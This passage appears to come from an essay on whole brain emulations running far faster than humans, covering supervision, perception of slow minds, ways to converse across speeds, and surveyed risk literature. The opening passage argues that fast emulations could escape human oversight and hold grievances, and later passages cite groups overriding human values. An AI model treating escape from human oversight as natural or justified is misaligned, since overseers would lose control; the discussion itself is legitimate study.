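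Human owners would also struggle to supervise such fast workers. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculates that an owner who checked on ordinary workers once a day would see them about once every three or four years of their time. He compares them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The top managers might work for millennia between checks. McCluskey doubts that a firm under close human control could compete with one whose managers were free to decide for themselves. If he is right, emulations might not stay enslaved for long, but they could still have a serious grievance against humans afterward, regardless of how slow humans seemed.

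Caplan is untroubled by his own forecast because he thinks emulations probably wouldn't be conscious. He says they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. He doesn't base this on their speed, but their speed could make other people more likely to agree with him. Timescale bias applies to fast beings as well as slow ones, and participants in the 2007 robot study attributed the least mind to the fast figures.

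A typical emulation would look stranger than those robots, and most people would probably take it for an insect. Hanson calculates that a robot body that felt natural to it would be two millimetres tall. Its legs would be about 850 times shorter than ours but take 1,000 times as many steps a second, so it would move at roughly human walking pace.

From the robot body, a pedestrian would look almost a mile tall, and each of his steps would seem to last about eight minutes. But his apparent size would make up for most of his slowness. Measured in the emulation's own metres and seconds, he would move at about 1.2 metres per second, close to an ordinary stroll, so the emulation would be able to see him moving. Only a minority of Hanson's emulations have robot bodies, however, and the rest would see people through cameras, if at all.

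Most humans would deal with emulations by text or video, where the speed could also mislead them. An emulation that answered a question in two seconds could have thought about it for half an hour. The person reading the answer might assume it was automatic, much as Tan's participants thought the chatbot's quickest replies were the least thoughtful. In the early years, humans would own the hardware and run the courts, so their mistakes about fast minds could harm emulations before emulations had the power to do much harm to humans.

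### Slowing down to talk

An emulation could slow down to talk with a human, which would make the conversation feel normal and use very little computing. The io9 journalist's conclusion that most emulations would find talking with humans excruciating is therefore true only if they stay fast. The table shows three ways for an emulation that normally runs at 1,000 times human speed to spend one clock hour talking with a human. One unit of computing runs an emulation for an hour at human speed.

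| Choice | How long the talk feels | Computing used | What the emulation misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk at full speed | 42 days, mostly waiting | 1,000 units | Little, if it can work while it waits |
| Slow to human speed | 1 hour | 1 unit | 42 days of its colleagues' lives |
| Keep working and send a slowed copy | 1 hour, for the copy | 1,001 units | The conversation |

The main drawback of slowing down is missing those 42 days. Hanson expects emulations to work in close teams whose members mostly socialize with one another. An emulation that slowed down for an hour to talk with its brother might return to find that its team had finished the project and built up six weeks of shared jokes that it didn't understand.

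This is less of a problem than it sounds. If the emulation slowed down to talk with its brother for an hour each calendar day, it would miss 42 of the 1,000 days its colleagues lived through in that time. That is about 15 days per subjective year, or a short annual holiday. The brother would hear from it daily, while the emulation would go more than two and a half subjective years between conversations. They would stay in touch, though the emulation might forget much of what he had said.

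A whole team could also slow down together, so that nobody missed anything the others did, but rival teams would still get six weeks ahead. Employers in Hanson's very competitive economy might not allow the slowdown, though losing about 4% of a worker's time would not be ruinous.

Slowing down takes few resources, but it helps only if emulations want to talk with humans. Emulations whose work never involved humans would have as little reason to slow down for them as to watch recordings of them.

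### Copies as go-betweens

Emulations could avoid the absence by sending copies. Hanson thinks they would routinely make what he calls "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire. An emulation could make a spur, run it at human speed for an hour's conversation, and speed it up to report back. A ten-minute report would take 0.6 clock seconds, and the copy would add 0.1% to the emulation's computing costs for the hour.

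But the original would get only a report. Unless emulations learned to merge their memories, any sympathy the copy developed would disappear when it ended. The human might also be upset to learn that the person he had just got to know no longer existed, even if the emulation saw the copy's end as only choosing not to remember a conversation.

An emulation could instead keep a permanent copy living at human speed, for a thousandth of the cost of a fast worker. This envoy would know its human neighbours for years and see them move normally. But its original would live a thousand years for every year the envoy lived, so the envoy would soon know its neighbours far better than it knew the emulation it represented. It would also have the low status of other slow minds.

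A chain of intermediaries might reduce that problem. With three between a human and an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, each mind could run about 5.6 times faster than the one before. No one would have to deal directly with a mind that looked motionless. But each intermediary would pass on a summary, and a human's plea for help might lose much of its force by the time it reached the fastest emulation.

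Communication delays alone needn't separate emulation and human societies. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson points out that human cultures stayed integrated even when messages took weeks. If emulations run 1,000 times faster than humans, three of their subjective weeks pass in half an hour of clock time. A person could often answer within that time, but nobody could keep doing so all night.

Retired emulations might make better go-betweens. Those running near human speed would have time for human neighbours, remember how the fast world worked, and depend on many of the same property laws as humans. They would also have a personal interest in persuading fast emulations that slow minds matter. Humans might want emulations of themselves to represent them, but Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so at first nobody could be emulated and also go on living as a human.

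### What writers on emulation risk discuss

Much of the writing about the dangers of emulations concerns problems other than whether they would see humans as mindless. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, argues that competition could favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though they could also help solve problems that require global cooperation. An emulation willing to delete itself for its group might well sacrifice a human too, even if it believed the human had a mind.

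Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that open emulation research would make the technology safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous otherwise. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, treats emulation as an unstable stage that might help people build safe artificial intelligence. If she is right that it is unstable, emulations might not have long to form habits of ignoring humans.

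Other writers discuss which minds matter. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy, because nobody is sure of their moral status. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a book by Bostrom, summarizes his view that biological humans might lead poor and meagre lives in an economy of digital minds, whose well-being might matter more than that of humans. Neither this view nor Shulman and Bostrom's later argument about resources depends on misjudging human minds.

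No well-known work uses the 2007 experiments to predict how emulations would treat humans. McCluskey's comment addresses a related question but doesn't mention the experiments. He expects emulation managers to empathize with their emulation workers for the same reason human managers empathize with human workers. He writes that it "seems less clear" whether emulation managers would act as if they had empathy for humans.
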